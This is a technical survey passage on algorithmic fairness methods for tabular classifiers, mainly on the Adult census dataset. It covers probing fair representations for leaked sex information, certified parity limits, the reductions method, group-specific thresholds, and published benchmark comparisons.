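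Even this is weak evidence that the representation hides sex, because the probe was only a retrained last layer. On an ordinary network with the sex column among its inputs, the same kind of probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 65%. Since it missed so much there, it may miss a lot in other representations too.

Plain accuracy can also hide a leak completely. Suppose that r takes only three values, and that 1,000 women and 2,000 men are distributed as follows:

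| Value of r | Women | Men | Share of all women | Share of all men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 600 | 50% | 30% |
| B | 300 | 700 | 30% | 35% |
| C | 200 | 700 | 20% | 35% |

Men are the majority in every row, so always predicting "man" gives the highest plain accuracy, just as it would if r revealed nothing. But a probe that predicts "woman" for A and "man" for B and C identifies 50% of the women and 70% of the men, a balanced accuracy of 60%. Finding such rules requires changing the probe's threshold as well as the measure. McNamara and colleagues show that the best rule for balanced accuracy predicts "woman" whenever the estimated probability of "woman" exceeds women's share of the data, so the threshold on Adult is one third instead of one half.

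### From guessing sex to a limit on the gap

Balanced accuracy is useful because it converts directly into a gap in positive predictions. LAFTR's loss relies on the same link, since any classifier built on r can double as a guess about sex. If it gives a positive prediction to a share a of women and a smaller share b of men, reading a positive prediction as "woman" gives

balanced accuracy = ½ × (a + 1 − b)

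and therefore

gap = a − b = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The accuracy of the best possible guess therefore limits the gap any vendor can produce. If no rule can guess sex from r with a balanced accuracy above 60%, the gap cannot exceed 20 points.

The same limit has another form, the total variation distance between the women's and the men's representations:

TV = ½ × Σ |share of women at r − share of men at r|

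In the example this is ½ × (20 + 5 + 15) = 20 points. Approving everyone at the values where women are overrepresented gives the largest possible gap. Here that means approving only those at A, who make up 50% of women and 30% of men. Approving those at C as well would reduce the gap to 5 points.

A hostile vendor could use the best guess about sex as its classifier, so the limit is exact. For demographic parity, the last step of the test therefore needs no new search if the vendor does not need to predict income. A separate search is useful for finding classifiers that predict income well and still have a large gap, and for measuring gaps in error rates.

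However, a probe's result gives only a lower bound on the largest possible gap. If the best probe found reaches 60%, a gap of 20 points is certainly possible, but a better probe might show that 40 points is possible. To guarantee that the gap stays below some level, the data owner needs an upper bound that holds for all possible probes.

Even a guarantee on the gap in percentage points barely limits the ratio between the groups' rates. Suppose r unmistakably marks 1% of the men and reveals nothing else. The gap can then be at most one point, but a vendor that approves only the marked men approves no women. McNamara and colleagues therefore give a separate limit for the ratio, which depends on the single most revealing value of r.

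They also use the information that r carries about sex to derive an upper bound on the gap, but the bound is loose. For the leakage limit of 0.1 that Song and colleagues set on Adult, it guarantees only that the gap stays below about 66 points.

### What stronger probes recover

Shen and colleagues tested representations of Adult with a seven-layer network. The owner in their experiment doesn't know what vendors will predict, so they replaced the income label in the older methods with the task of rebuilding the record. The table gives balanced accuracy for both sex and income. The measured gap comes from a network trained to predict income, and the possible gap follows from the accuracy on sex:

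| Representation | Accuracy on sex | Accuracy on income | Measured gap | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding only | 84.6% | 81.1% | 17.7 points | 69.2 points |
| Beutel and colleagues | 82.7% | 80.0% | 18.7 points | 65.4 points |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 74.5% | 72.7% | 14.5 points | 49.0 points |
| Zemel and colleagues' prototypes | 66.7% | 64.8% | 9.7 points | 33.4 points |
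| FFVAE, another autoencoder | 62.8% | 61.0% | 4.4 points | 25.6 points |
| Shen and colleagues | 57.3% | 68.1% | 2.9 points | 14.6 points |

The adversarial method of Beutel and colleagues removed almost no information about sex. The average for the prototypes is misleading, because accuracy varied between runs by 17 points on sex and 15 on income. In some runs the representation probably collapsed and revealed nothing about either, while in others it revealed nearly everything. Shen and colleagues' own method, which penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy, hid sex best and kept more information about income than FFVAE, but it still lost 13 points of balanced accuracy on income. The older methods ran without the income label, so these results don't show how they perform in their original form.

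Cerrato and colleagues kept the label and tested eight methods on six datasets, including Adult, fitting about 110,000 AutoML probes. The probes scored close to chance at strong fairness settings when the method added random noise to the representation or rounded it coarsely. They often scored well above chance on methods that do neither, including gradient reversal and the prototypes. Yet on Adult, most of the eight methods traded accuracy for parity at about the same rate in their own income predictions, so a data owner who checked only those predictions would have had no warning of what the representation still revealed.

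A theorem explains why a learned representation can still reveal sex. If an encoder gives every distinct record a distinct representation r, one could in principle recover the record from r, so r contains exactly as much information about sex as the record did. Moving the representations of women and men closer together makes that information harder to find but doesn't remove it. Noise and rounding can remove it, because different records can then end up with the same r.

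The theorem as printed is too broad, because it requires only that the network's activation function never map two inputs to the same output, and the weights can merge records too. For example, an encoder whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same r. Trained weights will rarely merge many records by accident, though, so the argument is still a good reason to distrust an ordinary network that appears to hide sex. It also applies to Shen and colleagues' encoder, although they found that deeper and wider probes recovered only slightly more.

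### Certified limits

Balunović and colleagues replace the single encoder with two, one for women and one for men. Each is a normalizing flow, a network that can also run backwards. If we know the probability of each record in each group, we can therefore calculate exactly how likely r is to come from a woman or a man, and so make the best possible guess of the person's sex. Each flow keeps all the information in a record, but a woman and a man with different records can share the same r, so r can still hide sex.

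On Adult, the calculated limit on balanced accuracy was 61.1%, and the probe reached 59.6%. The limit guarantees a parity gap of at most 22.2 points, compared with the probe's gap of 19.1. Accuracy on income was 84.4%, about 1.6 points below the adversarial methods.

The certified limit is larger than the 17.2-point gap of the unconstrained logistic regression, but it protects against hostile vendors, who could produce a gap of about 70 points from representations that don't hide sex. The encoder needs each person's sex as an input, so it encodes otherwise identical women and men differently.

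The certificate also depends on estimated probabilities. If the estimates are wrong, the true limit is higher by an amount that usually can't be calculated. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) object in *FARE* that estimating such probabilities with high confidence requires restrictive assumptions about the data. They ask for a limit that holds with a stated probability for the sample at hand, whatever the population looks like and whatever classifier the vendor trains. The guarantee in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* doesn't meet the last condition, because it covers only models whose output changes gradually with r. This excludes decision trees, whose output jumps.

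FARE meets these conditions by using a decision tree as the encoder. Everyone in the same leaf of the tree gets the same r, so the owner can count the women and men at every possible value, as in the invented table with A, B and C. The best balanced accuracy is then

½ × Σ (the larger of the share of all women and the share of all men in the leaf)

which gives ½ × (50% + 35% + 35%) = 60%. These counts come from a sample, so FARE replaces them with upper confidence limits. For the 3,000 people in the example, allowing for sampling error in the three leaves raises the limit on the gap from 20 to about 27 points. Uncertainty about the leaves' sizes and the overall share of women raises it further. More leaves preserve more information about income but contain fewer people each, which loosens the certificate.

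Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on patient records, with age as the protected attribute, and on newer census data in place of Adult. One representation of the patient records had a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certified limit of 39.1 at 95% confidence. They trained 24 more classifiers on it, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had gaps much larger than 26.2 points, but none exceeded the limit. The certified limit can be much further above the measured gap than it was here. When the researchers reused representations of the patient records for a different prediction task, one with a measured gap of at most 20 points had a certified limit of 73.

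### What a parity guarantee leaves open

Even a perfect certificate for demographic parity permits the largest possible gap in false negative rates. Suppose that r is a single yes-or-no entry for 100 women and 100 men, with base rates close to Adult's:

| | People | "Yes" in r |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | 10 | 10 |
| Low-earning women | 90 | 0 |
| High-earning men | 30 | 0 |
| Low-earning men | 70 | 10 |

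Ten people of each sex have a "yes", so r by itself reveals nothing about sex and the total variation distance is zero. But a classifier that approves everyone with a "yes" approves all of the high-earning women and none of the high-earning men, because r reveals a lot about sex within each income class. LAFTR had a milder form of this problem on Adult, where the version trained for parity had an FNR gap of 21.7 points.

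Shen and colleagues prove that such extremes are impossible if r also predicts the vendor's label well, and they calculate how large the gaps can be for any given accuracy on sex and on the label. On Adult, these limits are of little use. For their best representation, the FPR and FNR gaps averaged 2.4 points, while the limit on that average was 76.3. The limit on the FNR gap alone was 100 points, the largest gap possible.

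An owner who knows the label can get a tighter limit by running the test separately within each income class, much as CFAIR trains one adversary per class. The result among high earners limits the FNR gap, and the result among low earners limits the FPR gap. FARE's certificate extends to both gaps, though on the patient records the equalized-odds certificates loosened faster than the parity ones as accuracy rose. Adult also has few high-earning women, which would make a tight limit harder to get. The limits would apply only to predictions of whether income exceeds $50,000, so a vendor that predicted something else from the same representation would need a new test with labels for that outcome.

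## Running two simpler baselines: weighted retraining and group-specific thresholds

A developer who needs one classifier for one known task can do without adversaries and encoders and use one of two baselines built on an ordinary learning algorithm. The reductions method trains the classifier repeatedly with different weights on the records. Group-specific thresholding uses a single trained model and adjusts only the cut-off for each group. Both work with almost any kind of model, so they are a good test of whether the more elaborate methods justify their added complexity.

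### Retraining with adjusted weights

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, return to the problem that Zafar and colleagues replaced with a covariance. They minimize the error rate while limiting the gaps in the error rates themselves. For equalized odds the limits are

−ε ≤ P(ŷ = 1 | y, z) − P(ŷ = 1 | y) ≤ ε

for each sex z and each true class y. Each limit compares one sex with everyone in the same class, so the gap between women and men can exceed ε. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, warns that in one software version the gap can reach twice the limit. With two groups, this happens only if they are equally large. Women make up 15% of the high earners and 39% of the low earners in the Adult test set, so there the gap can reach 1.18ε in the FNR and 1.64ε in the FPR.

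The method treats the problem as a game. Each limit k gets a multiplier λ_k, which is a price for breaking it, and the two players compete over

L = error rate + Σ λ_k × (gap_k − ε)

The learner chooses a classifier to minimize L, and the second player chooses the multipliers to maximize it. If the classifier breaks a limit, the second player can increase L by raising that limit's multiplier, so the learner has to weigh accuracy against the penalty. When neither player can gain by changing its choice, the classifier has the lowest error rate that the limits allow. A cap B on the sum of the multipliers keeps the penalties finite.

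Training approaches this balance in rounds:

1. The learner trains the best classifier for the current multipliers.
2. The multipliers of broken limits grow exponentially, at the expense of the others.
3. Training stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from the average of its choices so far.

The first step is ordinary training on weighted records. The multipliers add an amount δ to the cost of a positive prediction, with a separate δ for each combination of sex and true class. Within a class the amounts cancel out:

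number of women × δ(women) + number of men × δ(men) = 0

Suppose δ is −0.5 for high-earning women. With 590 of them and 3,256 high-earning men, δ is +0.09 for the men. The penalty for missing a high earner is then 1.5 for a woman and 0.91 for a man, compared with 1 for each in ordinary training. For low earners, the adjustment can reverse a label. If δ is −1.2 for low-earning women, the penalty for a positive prediction is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is lower than the penalty of 0 for the correct negative prediction. The learner then trains on these women as if they were high earners, with a weight of 0.2.

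For each person, the final classifier picks one of the classifiers from all the rounds at random and uses its prediction, so someone near the boundary who applied twice might get different answers. This randomness solves the problem of non-convexity that Zafar and colleagues faced. Choosing at random between two classifiers' predictions averages their error rates, whereas averaging the weights of two fair classifiers can produce an unfair one.

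The multipliers depend on actual mistakes, regardless of their distance from the boundary. One woman at distance 4 therefore can't offset four men at distance 1, although she could under a covariance constraint. Each round still uses a surrogate for weighted error, because the theory assumes a learner that minimizes that error directly, while logistic regression minimizes its usual smooth loss.

The guarantees are also loose. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the proof allows the gap on the training data to exceed its limit by up to 10 points and training to take up to 35 million rounds, though real runs are far shorter.

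A developer who wants a classifier without randomness can try a grid of values for δ and keep the best result. For equalized odds with two groups, the grid has two dimensions. When Agarwal and colleagues split Adult into four groups by sex and race, the grid would have had six dimensions, and they considered that too much computation.

### Results of the reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues trained logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, on 75% of Adult and tested them on the rest. Every method received sex as a feature. They report the results in plots, not tables. On Adult, as on two of the other three datasets, most methods closed much or all of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The reductions method matched or beat reweighing, relabelling of records near the boundary, and group-specific thresholds, up to statistical uncertainty.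 Across the datasets, reweighing often left a substantial gap, and relabelling was often both less accurate and less fair than another method.

Group-specific thresholds and the reductions method both left gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the thresholds sometimes produced more errors. This may be partly because the thresholds were set to achieve exact equality, while the reductions method could stop at a gap of one or two percentage points, which is too small to detect with a test set of this size.

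### One threshold for each group

Group-specific thresholds require a trained score and a set of records with known sex and income. Hardt and colleagues start from each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve runs from (0, 0), where nobody gets a positive prediction, to (1, 1), where everybody does.

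Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this plot. Their thresholds can differ, but their curves usually meet only at the endpoints and perhaps at one crossing, which may be a poor operating point.

Choosing between thresholds at random lets a lender reach more combinations of true and false positive rates. If the lender applies a strict threshold to a random half of the men and a lenient one to the rest, the men's rates fall halfway between the two points on their curve. Mixing thresholds in all proportions fills in the convex hull, the area enclosed by straight lines between points on the curve. The lender can then choose any point that lies in both groups' hulls. At each false positive rate, the top of the lower hull is the highest true positive rate both groups can reach, so the group that the model predicts less well sets the limit. The lender can bring the other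 group to that point only by randomizing some of its decisions, which makes its predictions worse.

Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have equal true positive rates. When scores are finely graded, a single threshold for each group achieves the required rate, so no random decisions are needed.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, noticed that the threshold tool in the Fairlearn software package gave different results on identical runs because it mixes thresholds at random, using its own random seed, which had not been set. Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable, but chance could still determine whether an applicant is rejected.

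### Permitting a gap of r

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, extend the method to any permitted gap r. Let f be a group's FPR and t its true positive rate. With the group sizes of the Adult test set, the problem is to minimize the number of errors,

4,831 × f(women) + 590 × (1 − t(women)) + 7,604 × f(men) + 3,256 × (1 − t(men))

subject to

- −r ≤ f(women) − f(men) ≤ r
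- −r ≤ t(women) − t(men) ≤ r
- each group's point (f, t) lies in its own hull

Every part is linear, so this is a linear program, and Cruz and Hardt's solver usually needs only a few seconds.

The unconstrained classifier of Zhang and colleagues gives a small example. Its published results contain only yes-or-no predictions, so each ROC curve has just three points: the two ends and one in between, which is (2.5%, 55.1%) for women and (9.2%, 63.3%) for men. Solving the program gives:

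| Permitted gap | FPR, women | FPR, men | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.5% | 9.2% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| 5 points | 3.8% | 8.8% | 55.7% | 60.7% | 85.3% |
| 0 points | 8.4% | 8.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 83.6% |

The solution for a gap of zero is the point where the two hulls cross. To reach it, the lender accepts a random 6% of the women the classifier had rejected and rejects a random 9% of the men it had accepted. This adds about 300 women, only 16 of them high earners, and removes about 240 men, 180 of them high earners. Reducing the gap from five points to zero lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, more than twice the loss from reducing it to five.

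The adversarially debiased classifier was 84.5% accurate with a largest gap of 1.1 points. At the same gap, this crude correction is 84.0% accurate. That figure is slightly inflated because the correction was fitted and evaluated on the same records. But the correction picks women without regard to their scores, whereas a lender with access to the scores would lower the women's threshold and accept those with the next-highest scores. The debiased classifier's half-point lead is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training works better than group-specific thresholds.

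### When thresholds are close to the best possible

Suppose a model output each person's true probability of being a high earner, given all the features and sex. Hardt and colleagues prove that setting thresholds on these probabilities, with random mixing where necessary, gives the most accurate classifier that any training method could produce from the same features while satisfying equalized odds.

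The theorem also has a version for imperfect scores, since real scores are only estimates. Let d be the largest difference, across all thresholds, groups and classes, between the error rates from the estimated scores and those from the true probabilities. The corrected classifier's error rate is then at most 2√2 × d above the best possible. If d is 2 points, that allows 5.7 points of extra error, more than half of the unconstrained classifier's improvement on Adult over always predicting the lower class. The theorem gives good reason to expect thresholds to work well when scores are accurate, but the bound is too loose to guarantee this for a particular dataset.

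Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases where thresholds fail badly. In one version, half of all people belong to the positive class. A person's group matches the true class 90% of the time, and another yes-or-no feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier predicts the class from the group alone, with 90% accuracy. Everyone in a group then gets the same prediction, so a later correction can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of a positive prediction, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Predicting from the feature alone would also satisfy equalized odds, with 80% accuracy.

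The failure comes from keeping only the yes-or-no prediction. The true probabilities of belonging to the positive class still contain the feature:

| | Feature is "yes" | Feature is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Group 0 | 31% | 3% |

Thresholds of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 accept exactly the people whose feature is "yes", which recovers the fair classifier.

Their second example can't be repaired in this way. It limits the model to a single feature, or to small weights, so the model relies on group membership, which predicts slightly better than the other feature. The other feature never enters the score, so no choice of threshold can make use of it. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training itself must take fairness into account. That advice is sound for very simple or heavily regularized models, but a flexible model is unlikely to ignore a feature that is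 right 80% of the time.

### The Cruz and Hardt experiment

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models to test whether such failures occur in real data. They argue that earlier comparisons treated thresholds unfairly in two ways. Those comparisons held thresholds to exact equality while allowing other methods a gap, and they used different base models for different methods. The linear program addresses the first problem, and a procedure called unprocessing addresses the second.

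Unprocessing takes a model trained with a fairness method and chooses the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are. If those scores are excellent, the threshold baseline can use them too, so a better base model no longer counts as a better way of closing the gap between groups.

The study has 20 pairings of base model and fairness method. The base models are gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Cruz and Hardt trained all four alone, with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, with a "correlation remover" that preprocesses the features, and with the reductions method. They also paired three with the grid-search version, and they included FairGBM, a form of gradient boosting with built-in fairness constraints. For each dataset they then did the following:

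1. They trained 50 models per pairing with randomly chosen settings, 1,000 in all.
2. They unprocessed every model on validation data and selected the single most accurate one.
3. They solved the linear program for that model at permitted gaps of 0, 1, 2 points and so on.
4. They compared the results on test data with all 1,000 original models.

With group-specific thresholds, this one model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap on all six datasets, within 95% confidence intervals. The prototypes could reach small gaps, but they lost a lot of accuracy. Among methods based on gradient boosting, the reductions method and FairGBM came closest to the thresholds. The reductions method took at least ten times as long to train as the base model.

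Cruz and Hardt advise taking the best unconstrained model and setting thresholds for each group. But on three of their five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method, the correlation remover twice and grid search once. They infer that these methods produced better scores. Chance may also have contributed, since each winning model was picked as the best of 1,000 on the validation data. Either way, a developer who wants the best threshold classifier may have to try scores from some fairness methods too.

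### How far the finding reaches

The main tests use five tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a newer and much larger census source than Adult, which is not among the six datasets. The protected attribute is race, divided into four groups. One task is income prediction, with 1.6 million records. Having so many records helps a model estimate probabilities well, and thresholds should be close to optimal when those estimates are good.

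The sixth dataset, a medical spending survey of 49,075 people, is a more relevant test because it is about the size of Adult. Group-specific thresholds did as well there as on the other datasets, but the confidence intervals were wide. Cruz and Hardt also suggest that scores from small datasets may be further from the true probabilities.

When the census tests were repeated with only white and black respondents, the most accurate model's gap was already below 10 points on four of the five tasks and below 1 point on two of them, so only the income task, with a gap of 16 points, was demanding.

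The study also leaves out covariance constraints and adversarial debiasing, two of the three methods at the centre of the Adult literature, because Cruz and Hardt chose methods with ready-to-use software. It includes the third, the prototype representation. The theory gives some reason to think thresholds would match the two omitted methods as well, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Group-specific thresholds need each person's protected attribute at decision time, which is legally risky for a US lender. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark whose only post-processing method is Cruz and Hardt's software, objects that obtaining sensitive information for every prediction is often infeasible. The reductions method needs the attribute only in training, so a developer who can't ask applicants for their sex can still use it. *FRAPPE* (2023) presents a post-processing method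 that also doesn't use the attribute at decision time, and reports results equal to or better than those of earlier post-processing methods.

### Later replies and tests

Cruz and Hardt's results on tabular data are evidence against the older view that methods acting during training typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, although a 2022 comparison did rank thresholds lower. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents that view, on the grounds that these methods optimize accuracy and fairness together. Doing so helps only if ordinary training would discard information that a fair classifier needs, as in the examples of Woodworth and colleagues.

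*Reranking individuals* (2024) gives a different argument for the idea behind unprocessing. It recommends judging fairness methods by how well their scores rank people within each group, and setting the yes-or-no labels afterwards. On Adult, it found that learned fair representations left the ranking within groups essentially random, which no choice of thresholds can fix.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend the optimization over hulls to several criteria at once. Demographic parity and equalized odds are linear in f and t, so they can enter the same program. Precision is a ratio, which would make the problem harder. Jiang and Dobriban therefore fix a target precision q and allow a margin of δ/2 on each side. With s = p × t + (1 − p) × f as the share of positive predictions in a group with base rate p, the condition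 becomes

(q − δ/2) × s ≤ p × t ≤ (q + δ/2) × s

which is linear once q is fixed. They solve the program for a range of values of q and keep the best solution. On COMPAS and the newer census income data, the method approximately satisfied all three criteria with an accuracy close to the best achievable, while changing few of the original predictions.

Narla tested Fairlearn's thresholds on eight tasks, once with a demographic parity constraint and once with an equalized odds constraint. The tests included no other fairness method, so they only check how the tool behaves in use. In the demographic parity test, 14 combinations of model and task started with a gap in positive predictions above 20 points. The gap narrowed in only nine of them, and two avoidable mistakes explain the other five.

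First, very small groups can distort the measured gap. On the census income data, the gap for gradient boosting appeared to widen from 30 to 37 points, but the test set included a group of only five Alaska Native respondents. Among groups with at least 30 people, the gap fell from 30 to 8 points.

The second mistake is choosing thresholds on the records that trained the model. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores on them poorly predict its scores for new people. On a small set of school results, thresholds chosen this way widened the gap from 24 to 36 points, while thresholds chosen on held-out records cut it to less than 1 point. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, held-out records gave somewhat smaller improvements, perhaps because they left less data for training. A developer whose data includes as few high-earning women as Adult must therefore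 divide their records among training the model, setting the thresholds and testing the result.

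## Reading the published comparisons

Cruz and Hardt found that group-specific thresholds match every other method they tested, but they did not use Adult and left out covariance constraints and adversarial debiasing. Other direct comparisons include some of what they left out, but the rankings differ, mostly because the researchers held different things fixed.

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler and colleagues, 2019) was one of the earliest published comparisons. Defrance and colleagues count one pre-processing method, three in-processing methods and no post-processing methods in it, so it can't be used to compare thresholds. Schelter and colleagues also found tuning problems in its code, which weaken its ranking. Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness measures rise and fall together, which suggests that a comparison needs only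 a few of them. However, a larger study showed three years later that parity and equal error rates can move in opposite directions on Adult.

### Eighteen variants on one logistic regression

*Through the Data Management Lens*, by Islam and colleagues, gives the fullest set of figures for Adult. The study compares 18 variants of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and an appendix adds three more. Pre-processing and post-processing methods all use logistic regression as the classifier, and the figures below are averages over five folds. One of the researchers, Babak Salimi, helped develop the method behind two of the variants, but their accuracies of 81% and 78% did not stand out.

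The unconstrained logistic regression had an accuracy of 84%. It gave women positive predictions at 0.27 times the rate for men. True positive rates for women and men differed by 9 percentage points, and false positive rates by 8.

Methods aimed at parity lost more accuracy than methods aimed at equalized odds. The seven parity variants averaged about 77% accuracy, and the four equalized-odds variants about 80%. Islam and colleagues suggest that the parity methods had to move the decision boundary further, because the classifier started far from parity and fairly close to equal error rates. That fits the difference in base rates between groups in Adult, which means that even a perfect classifier would have to lose accuracy to reach parity.

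The averages hide very different ways of reaching parity:

| Method aimed at parity | Accuracy | High earners found | Ratio of positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (logistic regression) | 84% | 56% | 0.27 |
| Resampling the training records | 77% | 21% | 0.79 |
| Making each feature's distribution alike for both sexes | 79% | 21% | 0.80 |
| Covariance constraint | 76% | 56% | 0.95 |
| Covariance minimized under a limit on the loss | 82% | 49% | 0.74 |
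| Changing predictions near the boundary | 76% | 78% | 0.95 |

Resampling and the last method differ by only one point of accuracy, but they make very different numbers of positive predictions. Their precision and recall imply that the resampled classifier gives a positive prediction to about 8% of people and the other to about 37%, compared with about 19% for the unconstrained classifier. Resampling thus narrowed the gap mainly by making fewer positive predictions, while the other method narrowed it by giving positive predictions to many people who aren't high earners. Comparing the methods at the same share of positive predictions would separate these effects from the loss in performance caused by parity itself.

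The two covariance rows also show how much the results depend on the setting, so a reader who saw only one would form a quite different opinion of the method. Raising the ratio from 0.74 to 0.95 lowered accuracy by six points, three times the drop from raising it from 0.27 to 0.74. Always predicting the lower class is about 75% accurate, so at the stricter setting the classifier is barely more accurate than that rule.

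For equalized odds, the covariance constraint kept accuracy at 82%. It cut the gap in false positive rates from 8 points to 2, but the gap in true positive rates only from 9 to 7. Quadrianto and colleagues had reported a much smaller gap of 1.8 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The constraint's formula may explain part of the difference. As Islam and colleagues describe it, the constraint takes the covariance over all misclassified people together, which is the version Zafar and colleagues proposed for the overall error rate. It does not control the false positive and false negative rates separately.

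Adversarial debiasing did worse in this comparison than in the paper that introduced it. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell had reported 84.5% accuracy, with gaps in true and false positive rates of about one point or less. Islam and colleagues, who used the code in the AI Fairness 360 software package, got 80%. The gap in false positive rates disappeared, but the gap in true positive rates stayed at 9 points. A developer who installs the same package should probably expect results closer to those of Islam and colleagues, since the method is known to be sensitive to its settings.

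The reductions method appears only in the appendix. When trained for equalized odds, it reached 81% accuracy, with gaps of 4 points in true positive rates and 1 point in false positive rates. When trained for parity, it reached 80% accuracy and a parity ratio of 0.90, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 9 points to 29. This is the clearest case on Adult of one fairness measure improving while another worsens.

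The smallest error-rate gaps came from a method that splits the training data in two. It fits a classifier on one part and uses the other to compute an upper limit on the gap that holds with 95% confidence. If the limit is too high, the method returns no classifier. On Adult, its gaps were 1 point and 0 points, and its accuracy was 79%.

### Why post-processing came out behind

Across the three datasets, Islam and colleagues report that post-processing methods were on average 2 to 5% less accurate than other methods with the same fairness target. They attribute the gap to post-processing acting late and without the features. Cruz and Hardt's experiment contradicts this result.

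Differences in the permitted gap could produce such a ranking even if the methods were equally good. The study ran each method at one setting, usually the one its developers recommend, and these settings impose different requirements. One in-processing method allows any result in which the lower group's rate is at least 80% of the higher group's. Another allows a small gap, weighted by the size of the group. The two post-processing methods for error rates require exact equality. Removing the last few points of a gap usually lowers accuracy the most. For the simple correction in the previous section, reducing the permitted gap from 5 points to zero lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, so a difference of that size between methods can come from the permitted gap alone.

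That can't fully explain the Adult results, because the equalized-odds correction didn't equalize the error rates. Its accuracy was 78%, with gaps between the sexes of 10 points in true positive rate and 7 in false positive rate, hardly better than with no correction. Yet the ratio of women's positive prediction rate to men's had risen to 0.97. These figures are consistent only if the correction overshot and favoured women. Suppose that it gave a positive prediction to 53% of high-earning women and 43% of high-earning men, and to 15% of low-earning women and 8% of low-earning men. Both sexes would then get positive predictions at a rate of about 19%, and the overall rates would match the published ones. If the same two gaps had favoured men, the ratio would have been near 0.4.

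The correction was meant to produce equalized odds but produced parity instead, and the error is too large and too consistent over five folds to be chance. The 6-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how much loss equalized odds requires. The procedure also changes finished yes-or-no predictions at random, whereas the one Cruz and Hardt tested sets thresholds on the scores.

The other two post-processing methods don't support the general claim on Adult either. The method that changes predictions near the boundary had an accuracy of 76%, one point below the average of the six earlier-stage variants aimed at parity. The method by Pleiss and colleagues had an accuracy of 74%, but it must also keep the scores calibrated, which none of the other methods had to do. It also had no direct counterpart, because no pre-processing or in-processing variant in the main comparison aimed at equal opportunity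 alone.

Cruz and Hardt compared the methods at equal gaps, so their later evidence is the better guide to the ranking, even though it comes from other data.

Some of the study's other findings favour post-processing. It was generally the fastest kind of method on Adult, and its results barely changed when Islam and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with four other types of model, whereas pre-processing results changed considerably. In a separate test on COMPAS, the researchers damaged the training data for half of the black defendants and a tenth of the others. Swapped or rescaled feature values hardly affected the fairness of post-processing, while most other methods lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy. Methods that equalize error rates during training also lost 8 to 20% on the fairness measure they targeted. Post-processing did suffer, though less, when missing race and outcome labels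 had to be filled in.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han and colleagues built the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*) to compare methods without differences in data preparation and base models. It covers only in-processing methods, with 45,079 training runs on 14 main datasets, including Adult. Every method on tabular data uses the same neural network with two layers of 256 neurons.

The unconstrained network gives a useful reference point for Adult. The figures are averages over ten runs with different splits and random seeds, followed by the standard deviation:

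| Measure | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.35% ± 0.34 | 85.21% ± 0.27 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 16.67 ± 0.69 points | 12.23 ± 0.72 points |
| Equalized-odds gap | 14.16 ± 3.12 points | 13.12 ± 2.65 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 7.93 ± 2.88 points | 8.81 ± 2.93 points |

The equalized-odds gap appears to be the sum of the FPR and FNR gaps, which was 14.9 points for the unconstrained logistic regression of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell. Two different models, prepared by different people, thus start with nearly the same gap. But the error-rate gaps vary about four times as much between runs as the parity gap does. A method with an equalized-odds gap of 11 points in a single run may not have reduced the gap at all, since an unconstrained network would sometimes score as well.

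Han and colleagues found the best balance of accuracy and fairness with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a penalty that few earlier comparisons had included. It measures whether people of the same sex have more similar scores than people of different sexes. With z as sex (0 or 1), s as the score and k as a similarity between two scores, a simple form is

HSIC = average over all pairs (i, j) of (z_i − z̄)(z_j − z̄) × k(s_i, s_j)

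Pairs of the same sex count positively and mixed pairs negatively, so the terms cancel if scores are no more alike within a sex than across the sexes. When the similarity k is the product of the two scores, the penalty is the squared covariance between sex and score, and so resembles the linear covariance constraint. When k instead falls off with the distance between scores, the penalty is far stricter, because it is zero only if women and men have the same distribution of scores. For two groups, it then equals the squared maximum mean discrepancy (the combination of average similarities that Louizos and colleagues use as a penalty) times a constant, about 0.05 on Adult. The developer adds the penalty to the ordinary loss with a weight, without training a second model.

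Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results that followed no consistent trade-off curve. Increasing the weight on fairness reliably reduced the gap for most other methods, but not for this one. LAFTR also trains against an adversary, yet it had the steadiest fairness results during training, so using an adversary can't by itself explain the scatter.

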